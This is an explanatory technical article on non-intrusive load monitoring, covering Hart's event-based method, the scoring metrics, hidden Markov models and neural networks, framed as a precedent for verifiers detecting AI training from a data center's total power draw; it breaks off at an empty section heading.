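# Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring as a Precedent for Identifying AI Workloads from a Data Center's Power Draw

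## What can a single power meter show?

Non-intrusive load monitoring (NILM) is a family of methods for working out which electrical appliances are running in a building, and how much power each one uses, from a single meter on the incoming supply. The engineer George Hart developed the idea in the 1980s as a simpler way for utilities to collect data on how their customers used electricity. His final report, *Nonintrusive appliance load monitoring with finite-state appliance models*, explains that the method is called nonintrusive because earlier techniques intruded onto the customer's property to put a sensor on each appliance. Most of the research since then has concerned homes. A more recent use concerns data centers, which also draw their electricity through a small number of supply points. A government might want to know, from outside, whether one is training an AI model.

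Suppose a house's meter reading jumps by 2,000 W, stays at the higher level for three minutes and then falls by the same amount. The extra draw comes to 100 watt-hours. Because the rise and fall match, the most likely explanation is a single load, such as a kettle, being switched on and then off, but the reading does not prove it. *Toward Robust Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Probability Model Framed Ensemble Method* lists the rated power of eighteen simulated household appliances. A 2,000 W stove from that list would produce the jump by itself, but so would a 1,400 W heater and a 600 W furnace starting together. A 2,500 W load starting just as a 500 W load stopped would also produce it. The jump gives no information about the electricity that was already flowing.

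### The total as a sum

NILM researchers write the meter's reading as a sum. At time *t*,

*y*(*t*) = *x*₁(*t*) + *x*₂(*t*) + … + *x*ₙ(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

Here *y* is the total power, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the powers of the N individual loads, and *e* is a remainder. The total over time is the aggregate signal. Some accounts leave out the remainder, such as the survey *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring Approaches for Disaggregated Energy Sensing*, which adds up only the active appliances. *NILMBENCH2026* (Kuloor, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household methods, includes a remainder made up of measurement noise and the consumption of every appliance that has no meter of its own. Noise is usually small and tends to average out, but the remainder can still be large, because an unmetered appliance may be an electric heater that runs all evening.

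*A review of current methods and challenges* (Rafiq, Manandhar and colleagues, 2024) calls working out individual loads from their total power an inverse problem. Each instant gives one equation for N unknown powers, and many combinations of loads satisfy it. Any method therefore needs more information, either from other electrical quantities or from how particular loads behave over time. The electrical pattern a method uses to recognize a load is called a load signature.

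One such quantity is reactive power. Real power, in watts, is the part that heats the water or turns the drum. On an alternating-current supply, motors and some other equipment also take in energy during part of each cycle and return it during another part. Reactive power, in volt-amperes reactive (var), measures this exchange. A plain heating element has almost no reactive power. Appliance tables usually give the power factor instead, which is real power divided by the product of voltage and current. In the same list of simulated appliances, the toaster has a power factor of 1 and the washing machine 0.45.

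This helps with the 2,000 W jump. If a power factor below 1 comes entirely from reactive power, the stove, with a power factor of 0.9, adds about 970 var, the heater and furnace together add about 740 var, and a kettle would add almost none. A meter that records both real and reactive power can therefore distinguish these three explanations, which are identical in watts, provided its readings are precise enough and nothing else changes at that moment.

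### Four classes of load

Hart sorted appliances by how their power draw changes. His web page, *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring*, lists three classes, and later reviews add a fourth for loads that never switch off.

An on/off load, such as a toaster, draws one level of power when it is on. A multi-state load, such as a washing machine, moves among several levels as it heats, turns and spins. A continuously variable load, such as a light dimmer or power drill, has no fixed set of levels. An always-on load, such as a mains-powered smoke alarm, draws the same amount day and night.

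These classes differ in how much the total power reveals about them. In NILM, an event is a change in the aggregate signal when a load switches on, off or between states. A toaster produces a pair of equal and opposite events, the pattern that Hart's original algorithm looked for. A washing machine produces a longer sequence that is harder to follow but more distinctive. A dimmer may produce no recurring step. The smoke alarm produces no events, so its few watts sit in the baseline and could equally come from any other constant load.

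Computers are hard to classify in this scheme. *Multi-State Energy Classifier to Evaluate the Performance of the NILM Algorithm* classes laptops as continuously variable loads, like dimmers and drills, whereas *Toward Robust Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Probability Model Framed Ensemble Method* treats both laptops and desktops as multi-state. The class is partly a choice by whoever builds the model, and the choice is not obvious for a machine whose power depends on its software.

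### How often the meter takes a reading

The sampling rate determines how much of a signature the meter captures. Rafiq and colleagues reproduce a 2013 table by Armel and colleagues that pairs sampling rates with the household appliances that methods could identify at each rate. The middle column of the table below applies those rates to the three-minute load.

| Sampling rate | How a 2,000 W load of three minutes appears | Appliances within reach |
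|---|---|---|
| Every 15 minutes | One reading about 400 W higher, or a smaller rise in two | A general split between base load and variable load |
| Every minute | Three or four raised readings | Fewer than ten types, such as fridges and heaters |
| Every second | About 180 raised readings, with sharp edges | Fewer than ten types, as at one minute |
| 10 to 15 kHz | The shape of the current within each mains cycle | 20 to 40 types, including toasters and computers |
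| Above 1 MHz | Very fast transients and electrical background noise | 40 to 100 individual appliances |

Many smart meters report every 15 minutes, and at that rate individual loads are almost impossible to identify. A 2,000 W kettle running for three minutes, a 1,200 W microwave running for five and a 400 W appliance running for all 15 each raise the average by 400 W. One-minute readings show a load's power level and rough duration, but they smooth out the brief surge when a motor starts. One-second readings keep more of that surge and separate loads that start ten seconds apart, which a one-minute meter can easily merge into a single step.

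The mains completes 50 or 60 cycles a second, so a meter sampling at kilohertz rates, or thousands of times a second, can record the shape of each cycle. A heating element draws current in a smooth wave, while many electronic power supplies draw it in short pulses, which show up as harmonics (components at multiples of the mains frequency). Two loads with the same wattage can therefore have quite different waveforms. Rafiq and colleagues note that such meters are often custom-built and expensive. The table gives no count of appliances for the range from 10 Hz to 2 kHz, and the megahertz methods need a separate stream of data for power consumption. The counts also come from homes, so they are at best a rough guide to other buildings.

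The labels "low frequency" and "high frequency" are best avoided because papers define them differently. Rafiq and colleagues draw the line at one reading per second, while *Machine learning approaches for non-intrusive load monitoring* (Nalmpantis and Vrakas, 2018) counts everything up to 1 kHz as low.

### Disaggregation, classification and detection

People use the same kind of record for tasks of very different difficulty, and the names are easy to confuse.

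Disaggregation means estimating each load's power over time from the aggregate signal. It is the most demanding of the tasks because it requires an estimate for every load at every instant, and because the errors are connected. Watts wrongly assigned to the heater will usually be missing from another appliance's estimate.

Classifying a single load's activity starts from a signal that contains only that load. For example, one could use a meter on a washing machine's own socket to tell whether the machine is heating water or spinning. Since this doesn't require separating the machine's power draw from that of other appliances, a good result doesn't show whether one could recognize the same activities from the meter for the whole house.

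Detection means determining whether a particular kind of load is present in the aggregate signal at all. *ADF & TransApp* (2024), which proposes a detection method for smart-meter data, notes that most NILM studies try to find when an appliance is on, while few try to find whether the household has one. A detector only has to answer yes or no, and it can use weeks of readings. One unmistakable washing cycle is enough to show that a household has a washing machine, but its absence is harder to establish because that requires some assurance that the machine would have shown up in the readings if it were there.

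Poor data can make even an easier question hard to answer reliably. *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* (2023) compared methods for detecting thirteen kinds of appliance from half-hourly readings. Some neural networks gave promising results, especially for certain appliances, but performance varied widely between methods. *ADF & TransApp*, reviewing results of this kind, calls the accuracy "far from perfect" for several appliances.

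### Keeping score

To train a method and to score it, researchers need ground truth, meaning separate measurements of each load, typically from a temporary meter on each appliance. The commonest score for disaggregation is the mean absolute error (MAE). One takes the gap in watts between estimated and true power at each reading, ignores its sign, and averages over all readings:

MAE = (1/*T*) × Σ |estimated power − true power|, where *T* is the number of readings.

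A mean absolute error (MAE) of 10 W is excellent for an electric heater but useless for a phone charger. To compare loads of different sizes, researchers divide the MAE by the load's mean power, which gives the normalized error (NMAE). They also compare each method with a constant-guess baseline, which always predicts the load's average power, to see what score is possible without recognizing anything.

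Methods that detect whether a load is on are scored by counting their correct and incorrect verdicts, and Nalmpantis and Vrakas give the standard formulas. Precision is the share of "on" verdicts that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), where TP counts true positives and FP false positives. Recall is the share of true "on" readings that the method finds, TP / (TP + FN), where FN counts the misses. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and is low whenever precision or recall is low. A method that outputs watts needs a threshold to convert each estimate into an "on" or "off" verdict. Kuloor and colleagues used 50 W for a fridge and 200 W for a microwave, and found that moving the thresholds by 20% changed F1 by 0.05 on average and left the ranking of methods largely unchanged.

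Evaluating a detector also requires its false-alarm rate, which is the share of observations without the target load that it flags anyway. When the target is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones.

MAE and F1 can disagree completely. Suppose a household runs a 1,200 W microwave for five minutes a day, and the meter takes 1,440 one-minute readings. The microwave's average power over the day is then 4.2 W. Here is how three imaginary methods would do:

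| Method | MAE | NMAE | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0 W | 4.2 W | 1.0 | No "on" verdicts | 0 | 0 |
| Constant guess of 4.2 W | 8.3 W | 2.0 | No "on" verdicts | 0 | 0 |
| Predicts 1,000 W in all five true minutes and in six wrong ones | 4.9 W | 1.2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.625 |

The method that never detects the microwave is wrong by 1,200 W in five readings and right in the other 1,435. It has the lowest MAE of the three, half that of the constant guess, and is correct about whether the microwave is on 99.7% of the time. Its NMAE of 1.0 is a warning sign because it means the error is as large as the average load, but it still has a better NMAE than the only method that detects the microwave. The same reversal occurs in real tests. When Kuloor and colleagues tested their methods on a microwave in a house that had supplied no training data, the constant guess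 had the lowest MAE but an F1 of 0.00. A low error in watts is therefore not evidence that a method can recognize a load that rarely runs.

### Training, inference and the outside verifier

In a data center, the loads to identify are computing jobs rather than appliances such as kettles and microwaves. Training is computing that adjusts an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, usually in repeated steps across many processors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that these processors work on different batches of data but have to share their corrections. Training typically keeps thousands of processors at or near rated power for several days to several months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

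Inference is running a trained AI model to answer requests. Its batches do not need to be closely linked, so its power draw varies with demand. A language model also tends to draw more power while it processes the prompt than while it generates the reply.

An agreement that limited training would give an outside party a reason to distinguish it from the use of trained models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a Prover, which is a company or state that has to demonstrate its compliance, and a Verifier that checks. If a rule restricts the development of AI models but not their use, the Verifier does not have to confirm every claim about what the chips are doing, and it can be enough to establish how much of the computing went into development and examine only that part. Power draw is one possible basis for separating the two. Metering a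 whole data center may take only a few standard electricity meters, whereas precise metering of individual chips could mean altering the servers and fitting thousands of devices. A meter on the supply also has no direct access to the model, data and code, which are among the Prover's most sensitive secrets. However, the total includes cooling and ordinary processors, and estimating and subtracting their consumption introduces error. Baker and colleagues therefore treat such classification as a supplement to other checks, too coarse to verify a ban on one specific type of training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies how to detect training from a data center's total draw, using simulated data.

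## How do event-based methods recognize appliances?

Event-based methods detect sudden changes in the aggregate signal and make little use of its level, because a rise of 1,500 W narrows down the cause far more than a total of 1,800 W does.

George Hart built the first event-based method at the MIT Energy Laboratory, with funding from the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for American utilities. Hart (1984), *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Data Acquisition Method*, described a cheap device for the meter socket that would identify a home's appliances and collect statistics on each. Hart, Kern and Schweppe then set out the procedure in a patent, *Non-intrusive appliance monitor apparatus*. Researchers usually date the field from Hart's 1992 paper in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring*.

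In *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (1989), Hart warned that the monitor he had made could sit unnoticed on a utility pole and reveal private life inside the house. From one home's record he had inferred that somebody took showers at noon, and the residents confirmed it. In another home, a water bed's heater ran for shorter periods when blankets covered the bed, so the record showed when someone had made it. Hart added that he would be surprised if governments did not already know how to monitor foreign embassies this way, though he had no evidence that they did.

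### From a meter reading to a named appliance

The procedure begins by removing changes that no appliance caused. A heating element with a fixed resistance draws power in proportion to the square of the supply voltage, so its consumption moves whenever the voltage does. The patent therefore scales every reading to what it would have been at a nominal 120 V:

normalized power = measured power × (120 / measured voltage)²

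In an example from Hart and colleagues, a load draws 840 W at 110 V. When the supply jumps to 120 V, the load draws 1,000 W, and the 160 W increase looks like a small appliance starting. Scaling the power readings to 120 V gives 1,000 W both before and after the jump, so the false event disappears.

The correction is exact only for a fixed resistance. In laboratory tests, Hart found that a coffee pot came close, because the water keeps its element at a steady temperature. A light bulb was less close because its filament's resistance rises as it heats up, and a refrigerator motor behaved in a more complicated way. In the house he monitored, scaling reduced the scatter in the refrigerator's reactive power but not in its real power. He thought the most likely cause was that the temperature and pressure in the compressor vary from one start to the next.

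The next task is to find the edges, or step changes in power. Hart's 1984 software took a reading every second or half-second and compared it with the reading at the start of the current steady period. A difference of more than 7 W or 7 var signaled a change. The software then waited until successive readings again differed by less than the threshold, and recorded the difference between the old and new steady levels as a single step. Waiting keeps the surge from a starting motor from distorting the step's size. The patent's preferred tolerance is looser, at 35 W or 35 var, held for two seconds. A tight threshold catches smaller loads but also picks up more electrical noise.

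Faster readings help separate loads that switch close together, but only up to a point. Hart found that most appliances took between a tenth of a second and a second to settle, though fans and refrigerators could take ten seconds. He concluded that two to ten readings a second would be reasonable.

Each step becomes a point on a chart, with the change in real power on one axis and the change in reactive power on the other. (American homes receive electricity on two 120 V lines, so the software records both changes on each line, or four numbers per step. Large appliances such as water heaters draw on both lines.) An appliance that switches many times leaves a clump of points, and a clustering algorithm groups points that lie close together, without needing a list of the appliances in the house. The software treats a cluster with many points as one appliance turning on or off. A stray point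 may come from a rarely used appliance, from noise or from two loads switching at once.

The software then matches each cluster of rises with a cluster of falls of about the same size, and pairs each rise with a later fall. Multiplying the power by the time between the rise and the fall gives the energy used. The matching has to allow for some difference in size, because the fall is often smaller than the rise. Many heating elements gain resistance as they warm up, and motors draw less power after starting up.

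A pair of on and off steps is enough to describe a kettle, but not a washing machine, which has several levels of power. Hart modeled such appliances as finite-state machines, which list an appliance's possible states and the moves allowed between them. For example, a three-way lamp goes from off to 100 W, then 150 W, then 250 W and back to off. Its steps are +100, +50, +100 and −250 W, which sum to zero. The steps around any closed loop must sum to at least approximately zero, because an appliance that returns to the same state should draw the same power. This rule eliminates many false models. The model also limits which steps can come next, since a refrigerator that is already running cannot start again.

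Hart preferred to model each appliance as a small state machine, because he calculated that a single machine for the whole house would have 65,536 states with just sixteen simple on/off appliances. In 1984 he had not yet worked out how software could learn these machines from the house's total power draw. *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* describes a portable instrument he later built that could learn them one appliance at a time. The instrument gave a frost-free refrigerator six states, three with the interior lamp on and three with it off.

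To name the appliances, the patent's method then compares each pair of clusters with a table of typical loads. A refrigerator should add 100 to 500 W on one line, and an electric water heater about 4,000 W split evenly between two. Timing also helps, because a burner on an electric stove switches on and off within seconds, whereas an oven's thermostat switches over minutes. Hart expected that a person would still have to decide some cases.

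### A worked example

Suppose a refrigerator, a kettle and a fan heater switch on and off over ten minutes while other equipment draws a constant 100 W. The readings are already normalized, and the edge detector uses the 35 W tolerance.

| Time | Total before and after | Step in real power | Step in reactive power | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:40 | 100 → 260 W | +160 W | +120 var | Refrigerator on |
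| 2:00 | 250 → 2,250 W | +2,000 W | 0 var | Kettle on |
| 3:30 | 2,250 → 3,750 W | +1,500 W | +30 var | Heater on |
| 5:00 | 3,720 → 1,720 W | −2,000 W | 0 var | Kettle off |
| 6:30 | 1,720 → 250 W | −1,470 W | −30 var | Heater off |
| 8:00 | 250 → 1,750 W | +1,500 W | +30 var | Heater on |
| 9:10 | 1,720 → 1,570 W | −150 W | −118 var | Refrigerator off |

The kettle's rise and fall are equal, and its run used 100 watt-hours. The heater's first run has a rise of 1,500 W and a fall of 1,470 W, because its element's power draw fell by 30 W as it warmed up. That drift is within the tolerance, so it doesn't register as an event. The average of the two steps gives about 74 watt-hours for the run. The refrigerator used about 22 watt-hours over eight and a half minutes.

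All three appliances were running at 4:00, but the method can still separate them because it only needs their power steps to occur at different times. If the heater had started in the same second that the refrigerator stopped, the meter would have recorded a single step that matched neither. The heater's second run hasn't ended when the ten minutes are up, so its energy is still unknown. The constant 100 W never produces a step, so the method doesn't attribute it to any appliance.

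The names in the last column assume the software has already learned these appliances. Ten minutes would not be enough to learn them, since the kettle switched on only once. Hart aimed for the software to learn a home's appliances within one or two months.

### How well it worked in houses

Hart's first trial, in his own home, accounted for less than half of the energy. He blamed weaknesses in the algorithm, the small number of appliances he had included and the mix of appliances in the house. A later prototype did better. Hart wrote in 1989 that in three homes it reported 75 to 90% of the on/off events of the appliances it had identified. That figure excludes appliances it never identified.

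*Non-Intrusive Electrical Load Monitoring, a Technique for Reduced Cost Load Research* (Norford and colleagues, 1992) describes a more careful test in four houses in the northeastern United States between the fall of 1987 and the spring of 1988. The monitor measured real and reactive power every second at the service entrance, while separate meters on selected appliances recorded averages over 5 or 15 minutes. The software modeled every appliance as either on or off.

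The software found all 25 of the appliances that had their own meters, but it tracked some much better than others. It was most accurate with water heaters. In one house, a heater drawing about 2,720 W produced 117 events, and only two were out of sequence. It was least accurate with electric stoves, because the detector needed three seconds of steady power to register a new level and the burners switched too quickly for that. In two of the houses, the software found the refrigerator only after the researchers adjusted a clustering setting.

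Missed events can cause large errors. In one case, the software missed a clothes dryer turning off on December 20 and turning on again the next day. It paired the first turn-on with the second turn-off, so the record showed the dryer running from late on the 20th until midday on the 21st.

The researchers repaired many such errors themselves. They inserted missing events according to an appliance's normal cycle and cut implausibly long pump runs to between one and three minutes. They also applied the rules for naming appliances by hand. The result of 25 out of 25 therefore came from the software and people who knew roughly what they were looking for. It also dates from the 1980s, when homes had far fewer electronic loads than they do now.

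### Start-up surges, harmonics and current waveforms

Two loads with the same real and reactive power appear at the same point on Hart's chart. This is a minor problem in homes but a serious one in commercial buildings. The patent *Transient event detector for use in nonintrusive load monitoring systems* attributes the difficulty to frequent equipment switching and to owners installing power-factor correction, which removes much of the reactive power that would distinguish one load from another. Norford and colleagues point out that corrected fluorescent lights, once running, may be indistinguishable from a computer or a space heater. The chart would be of little use for telling loads apart in a building full of corrected power supplies.

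One way around this is to use the start-up surge, or transient. A motor draws a high current that decays as the shaft gathers speed, while a fluorescent lamp draws little current until the arc strikes, and then more. Hart had recorded several kinds of transient in 1984 but left them out of his first algorithm because some varied from one start to the next, and a start-up surge doesn't help recognize when the appliance turns off.

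Leeb, Shaw and Kirtley built a prototype detector to extend the approach to commercial and industrial buildings (*Transient Event Detection in Spectral Envelope Estimates for Nonintrusive Load Monitoring*, 1995). The detector works on spectral envelopes, which are short-term estimates of the current at the mains frequency and at each harmonic (*Determination of Load Composition Using Spectral Envelope Estimates*). In Norford and colleagues' general description, software compares a new transient with stored patterns and accepts a match when the fit is good enough. It has to make the comparison at several time scales because a large motor starts more slowly than a small one of the same type.

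Much of a transient is nearly flat, with the rapid changes confined to short stretches. Software that matches only those stretches can sometimes recognize two overlapping start-ups, provided the stretches themselves do not overlap. Hart's detector would have had to wait for both start-ups to finish. Shaw, Leeb and colleagues later combined transient recognition with estimates of the loads' physical properties, using off-the-shelf hardware (*Nonintrusive Load Monitoring and Diagnostics in Power Systems*, 2008).

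Harmonics can also help identify a load while it is running. Hart used equipment that could take 64 samples per mains cycle to measure a house where the only sizable load to have switched on was a 1,400 W vacuum cleaner. The current was almost 16 A at the mains frequency, 3 A at the third harmonic and less than 1 A at the fifth. He judged that harmonics added little for large appliances, because reactive power already separated motors from heaters. He thought they could help with appliances under about 200 W, whose waveforms varied widely.

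To use harmonics, the software has to track their timing as well as their size. Two appliances that each draw 3 A at the third harmonic draw 6 A together if their waves line up, and nothing if the waves are exactly opposed. Adding the magnitudes gives the right total only when the waves line up. Hart also noted that an ordinary heater draws current at whatever harmonics are already in the supply voltage, so some of the harmonic current at the meter does not help identify the appliance drawing it.

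A voltage-current trajectory plots current against voltage through one full mains cycle. A plain heating element gives a straight line, because its current rises and falls with the voltage. A motor's current lags behind the voltage, so its line opens into a loop. A power supply that draws current in short pulses gives a line that is flat in the middle and turns sharply at the ends. To isolate the appliance that just switched on, software can subtract the waveform before the event from the waveform after it, as long as the other loads hold steady. Recording the waveform in this much detail requires kilohertz sampling rates.

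More recent work replaces many of the hand-written rules with machine learning. *A Survey of Traditional and Emerging Deep Learning Techniques* (2025) describes research by Kahl and colleagues, who trained an event detector to distinguish appliance switching from unrelated transients and greatly reduced false events. They also assembled WHITED, a collection of high-frequency recordings of appliance transients, and compared features designed by researchers with features that neural networks learned from the data. The learned features seemed able to replace the designed ones. Better features make edges easier to classify, but they don't help identify a load that produces no edge.

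### Loads without a clean edge

Small loads are the most obvious gap, because noise hides their steps and there are so many of them that their clusters overlap. This hardly mattered for Hart's purposes. Using consumption figures for 70 household appliances, he estimated that those drawing more than 200 W accounted for slightly over 70% of residential electricity, and that lowering the threshold to 75 W would raise the share to 98%. Missing the rest is acceptable for a utility, but not for someone who needs to know whether a particular small device is present.

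Like the smoke alarm, any load that never switches produces no event, however large it is. Hart's example was televisions of the time that kept their tubes warm while off. Their standby power would go undetected unless somebody unplugged them.

Gradual changes cause a different kind of failure. Hart recorded a dishwasher whose power climbed by about 250 W over almost two minutes, six times in one cycle. A person looking at the plot would recognize the ramp at once, but the edge detector turned it into a string of small rises, none of which matched any appliance. Hart left ramps out of his first algorithm, partly because he had found only the dishwasher producing them consistently.

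While a washing machine's drum agitates, its power jumps up and down continually even though the machine stays in one state. Treating each jump as an event would give the software far too many events to process. Hart suggested measuring how much the power fluctuates between the larger steps and using that as part of the signature. This may be more useful for computers than for kettles, since a computing job that repeats the same cycle for days starts and stops only once but could have a recognizable rhythm.

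Continuously variable loads are even harder to recognize, because they may produce no recurring step to cluster. In 1984 Hart concluded that the method could not recognize them satisfactorily, and he could only suggest discarding the periods when they were changing. That was acceptable in a house with few such loads, but would not be in a building where most of the power goes to machines whose draw depends on their software.

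Identical loads produce clean edges, but they all look the same. If a stove has two equal burners, the software can count how many are on but cannot identify which. Hart considered this good enough for load research, and it is good enough for many purposes.

Hart wrote in 1989 that a resident could also deliberately defeat the monitor by charging and discharging an energy store at short random intervals, which would hide the real steps among false ones. An observer would know from the false steps that somebody was hiding something, and Hart expected measures and countermeasures to escalate from there.

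## How do statistical models and neural networks split a total into parts?

An event-based monitor that misses an appliance switching on or off can be wrong for hours, like the one that recorded a clothes dryer running overnight. A method that also uses the total power level can correct such an error, because each new reading gives further evidence about which appliances are on.

### Combinatorial optimization

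Hart also proposed the simplest method of this kind, combinatorial optimization. It needs a list of the appliances in the house and the power each one draws in each of its states. For every meter reading, the software picks the combination of states whose total is closest to the reading. In symbols, it chooses the states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ that minimize

|*y*(*t*) − [*p*₁(*s*₁) + *p*₂(*s*₂) + … + *p*ₙ(*s*ₙ)]|

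where *y*(*t*) is the reading and *p*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ) is the power of appliance *i* in state *s*ᵢ.

Suppose a house has a 2,000 W kettle, a 1,500 W heater, a 900 W toaster and a 420 W dehumidifier, each either on or off. The heater and toaster are running, so the total should be 2,400 W, but the readings fluctuate by a few watts. The kettle and dehumidifier together would draw 2,420 W, a difference of 20 W.

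| Second | Reading | Gap if heater and toaster are on | Gap if kettle and dehumidifier are on | Software's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,404 W | 4 W | 16 W | Heater and toaster |
| 2 | 2,413 W | 13 W | 7 W | Kettle and dehumidifier |
| 3 | 2,398 W | 2 W | 22 W | Heater and toaster |
| 4 | 2,411 W | 11 W | 9 W | Kettle and dehumidifier |

If these answers were right, all four appliances would be switching every second. The jumps occur because the method treats each reading as a separate problem, as Batra, Kelly and colleagues (2014) explain in *NILMTK*, their paper on an open-source toolkit for comparing NILM methods. The answer for one second has no influence on the next, so a 9 W change in the total can make the method choose an entirely different set of appliances.

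The method also must attribute the whole reading to appliances on its list. If someone plugs in a 420 W projector that isn't on the list, the software will report that the dehumidifier is running. Even with a complete list, several combinations can fit the reading equally well, so *Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming for State-based Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2021) adds further constraints.

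With *N* appliances that each have *K* states, there are *K*ᴺ combinations, so checking all of them quickly becomes impractical as *N* grows. Hart avoided a single state machine for the whole house for the same reason. To limit the number of combinations, Batra and colleagues modeled only the appliances that used more than 5% of a home's energy.

One remedy for the jumping relies on appliances rarely changing state. *PHASED* (2020) solves for a whole stretch of readings at once, with an extra term that favors keeping each appliance in the same state from one reading to the next. A hidden Markov model is similar but assigns a separate probability to each kind of change.

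### Factorial hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves among states nobody observes directly. At each time step, the system stays in its current state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees a measurement that depends on the state. For a refrigerator, the hidden states might be "off" and "on", and the measurement would be its power.

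A factorial hidden Markov model runs one of these models for each appliance, side by side. The meter records only the sum of their outputs. In the additive form that Kolter and Jaakkola (2012), in *Approximate Inference in Additive Factorial HMMs with Application to Energy Disaggregation*, work with, the model has two parts:

Probability that appliance *i* moves from state *j* to state *k* = *P*ᵢ(*j*, *k*)

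*y*(*t*) = *μ*₁(*x*₁(*t*)) + *μ*₂(*x*₂(*t*)) + … + *μ*ₙ(*x*ₙ(*t*)) + noise

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the hidden state of appliance *i* at time *t*, and *μ*ᵢ is its average power in that state. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The most probable history of the house is then the one that minimizes this total over all readings:

[*y*(*t*) − predicted sum]² / (2*σ*²) − Σ ln *P*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ(*t*−1), *x*ᵢ(*t*))

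The first term penalizes a poor fit to the meter. The second penalizes unlikely changes of state.

In the four-appliance example, suppose *σ* is 10 W, all starting states are equally likely, and each appliance has a one in a thousand chance of switching in any second. Each switch then adds −ln(0.001), or about 6.9, to the total. Three possible histories of the four seconds compare as follows.

| History | Penalty for poor fit | Penalty for switching | Total |
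|---|---|---|---|
| Heater and toaster on throughout | 1.55 | 0.01 | 1.56 |
| Kettle and dehumidifier on throughout | 4.35 | 0.01 | 4.36 |
| Alternating every second | 0.75 | 82.9 | 83.6 |

The alternating history fits the meter best, but it requires twelve switches in three seconds, so its overall score is much worse. The model would still detect a kettle that actually came on, because ignoring a 2,000 W rise would add about 20,000 to the penalty for poor fit.

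The model's answer can be steady and still be wrong. If this toaster drew 920 W instead of the expected 900 W, the readings would center on 2,420 W, and the model would identify the kettle and dehumidifier for as long as the toaster ran. In the standard model, the chance that an appliance stays on also doesn't depend on how long it has been on, so a kettle that has supposedly been boiling for an hour is as likely to continue for another second as one that started a minute ago.

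The main practical difficulty is the amount of computing. Appliances change state independently but all contribute to the same reading, so the software can't work out one appliance's history without considering the others. Exact inference, which finds the most probable history with certainty, has to cover all *K*ᴺ joint states. Batra and colleagues describe a version that also considers every move between joint states, so the work for each reading grows with *K*²ᴺ. Fourteen on/off appliances have 16,384 joint states and about 268 million possible moves between them.

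### Kolter and Jaakkola's approximation

Earlier approximations avoided this computation but often got stuck on poor answers. One assigned states to one appliance at a time. If it attributed a jump in power to the wrong appliance, it then had to choose states for the remaining appliances based on that mistake.

Kolter and Jaakkola simplify the problem by assuming that at most one appliance changes state between two consecutive readings. Each step in the total then has a single cause, so the software can calculate separately how well each possible change explains it. If the total rises by 160 W, a refrigerator that adds 150 W explains the rise well and a 2,000 W kettle explains it very poorly, whatever else is running. Without this assumption, how well a change fits depends on what all the other appliances did at the same time.

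The method also lets an appliance be partly in one state and partly in another during the calculation. This makes no physical sense, but it makes the task a convex optimization problem, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. In practice, most appliances still end up wholly in one state.

The method fits the steps and the level of the total together and requires the same set of active appliances to explain both, because relying only on steps would repeat the weakness of event-based methods. It also includes a catch-all component for power that no modeled appliance explains. The method penalizes changes in this component, so it tends to stay flat between jumps, as the power of an unmodeled appliance often does.

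The assumption that appliances change one at a time works best when readings are frequent. Kolter and Jaakkola prove an upper limit on the probability that two appliances ever change in the same interval. The limit is proportional to the time between readings and grows roughly with the square of the number of appliances. A building with ten times as many appliances would need readings almost a hundred times as often to keep the same limit.

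The test used two weeks of data from one home, without a list of its appliances. The software collected stretches in which the power rose and later returned to its original level, grouped the similar ones, and produced nine typical patterns. Separate meters on the home's circuits were used only to check the results. Of the energy that the method assigned to a circuit, 87% belonged there. The method recovered about 60% of the circuits' energy overall, but less than 1% of the energy on the electronics circuit. That is a poor sign for identifying computers, though it comes from a single circuit in a single house.

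### The turn to neural networks

A person can often spot the washing machine in a household's power trace by its rapid swings and ramps. Programmers can write software to detect each of these features, but this takes a long time, and the software may fail when the trace is noisy. In image recognition, neural networks that learned their own features had overtaken systems with hand-written features in 2012. Kelly and Knottenbelt (2015) tried the same approach on household power in *Neural NILM*.

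A neural network is a formula with many adjustable parameters. During training, software compares the network's output with the correct answer for many examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Kelly and Knottenbelt trained a separate network for each of five appliances. The input was a home's total power over a window of time, and the correct answer was the appliance's power over the same period. Their examples came from UK-DALE, a dataset from five British houses in which meters on individual appliances took readings every six seconds.

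Researchers have compared three neural network designs for this task. A recurrent network processes the readings in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. A denoising autoencoder, a type of network originally used for jobs such as removing grain from photographs, treats all the other appliances as noise and tries to recover the target appliance's power draw. The third network estimates only when the appliance started, when it stopped and its average power draw. These three values describe the appliance's run as a rectangle on a plot of power over time, which is enough detail for many purposes.

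The window has to be long enough to contain most of an appliance's cycle, so the kettle's network used 13 minutes of readings and the dishwasher's used about two and a half hours. Too long a window can also hurt performance. When Kelly and Knottenbelt doubled the refrigerator's window from 512 to 1,024 readings, the rectangle network's F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.68, and the autoencoder learned nothing useful.

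The autoencoder and the rectangle network had higher F1 scores than combinatorial optimization and a factorial hidden Markov model on all five appliances in a house that had supplied no training data. The recurrent network did worse than the older methods on the dishwasher and washing machine, possibly because important parts of these appliances' cycles can be more than a thousand readings apart. Kelly and Knottenbelt cautioned that their hidden Markov model was neither state of the art nor especially tuned, so the comparison doesn't show how the best version would have done.

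Kelly and Knottenbelt subtracted each window's own average before giving it to a network, a choice that became important later. The network could then ignore loads that are always on, and it seemed to generalize better to new houses. But the subtraction also discarded the absolute power level, which the older methods depend on. Kelly and Knottenbelt thought there was probably a way to keep both advantages.

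### Sequence-to-point learning

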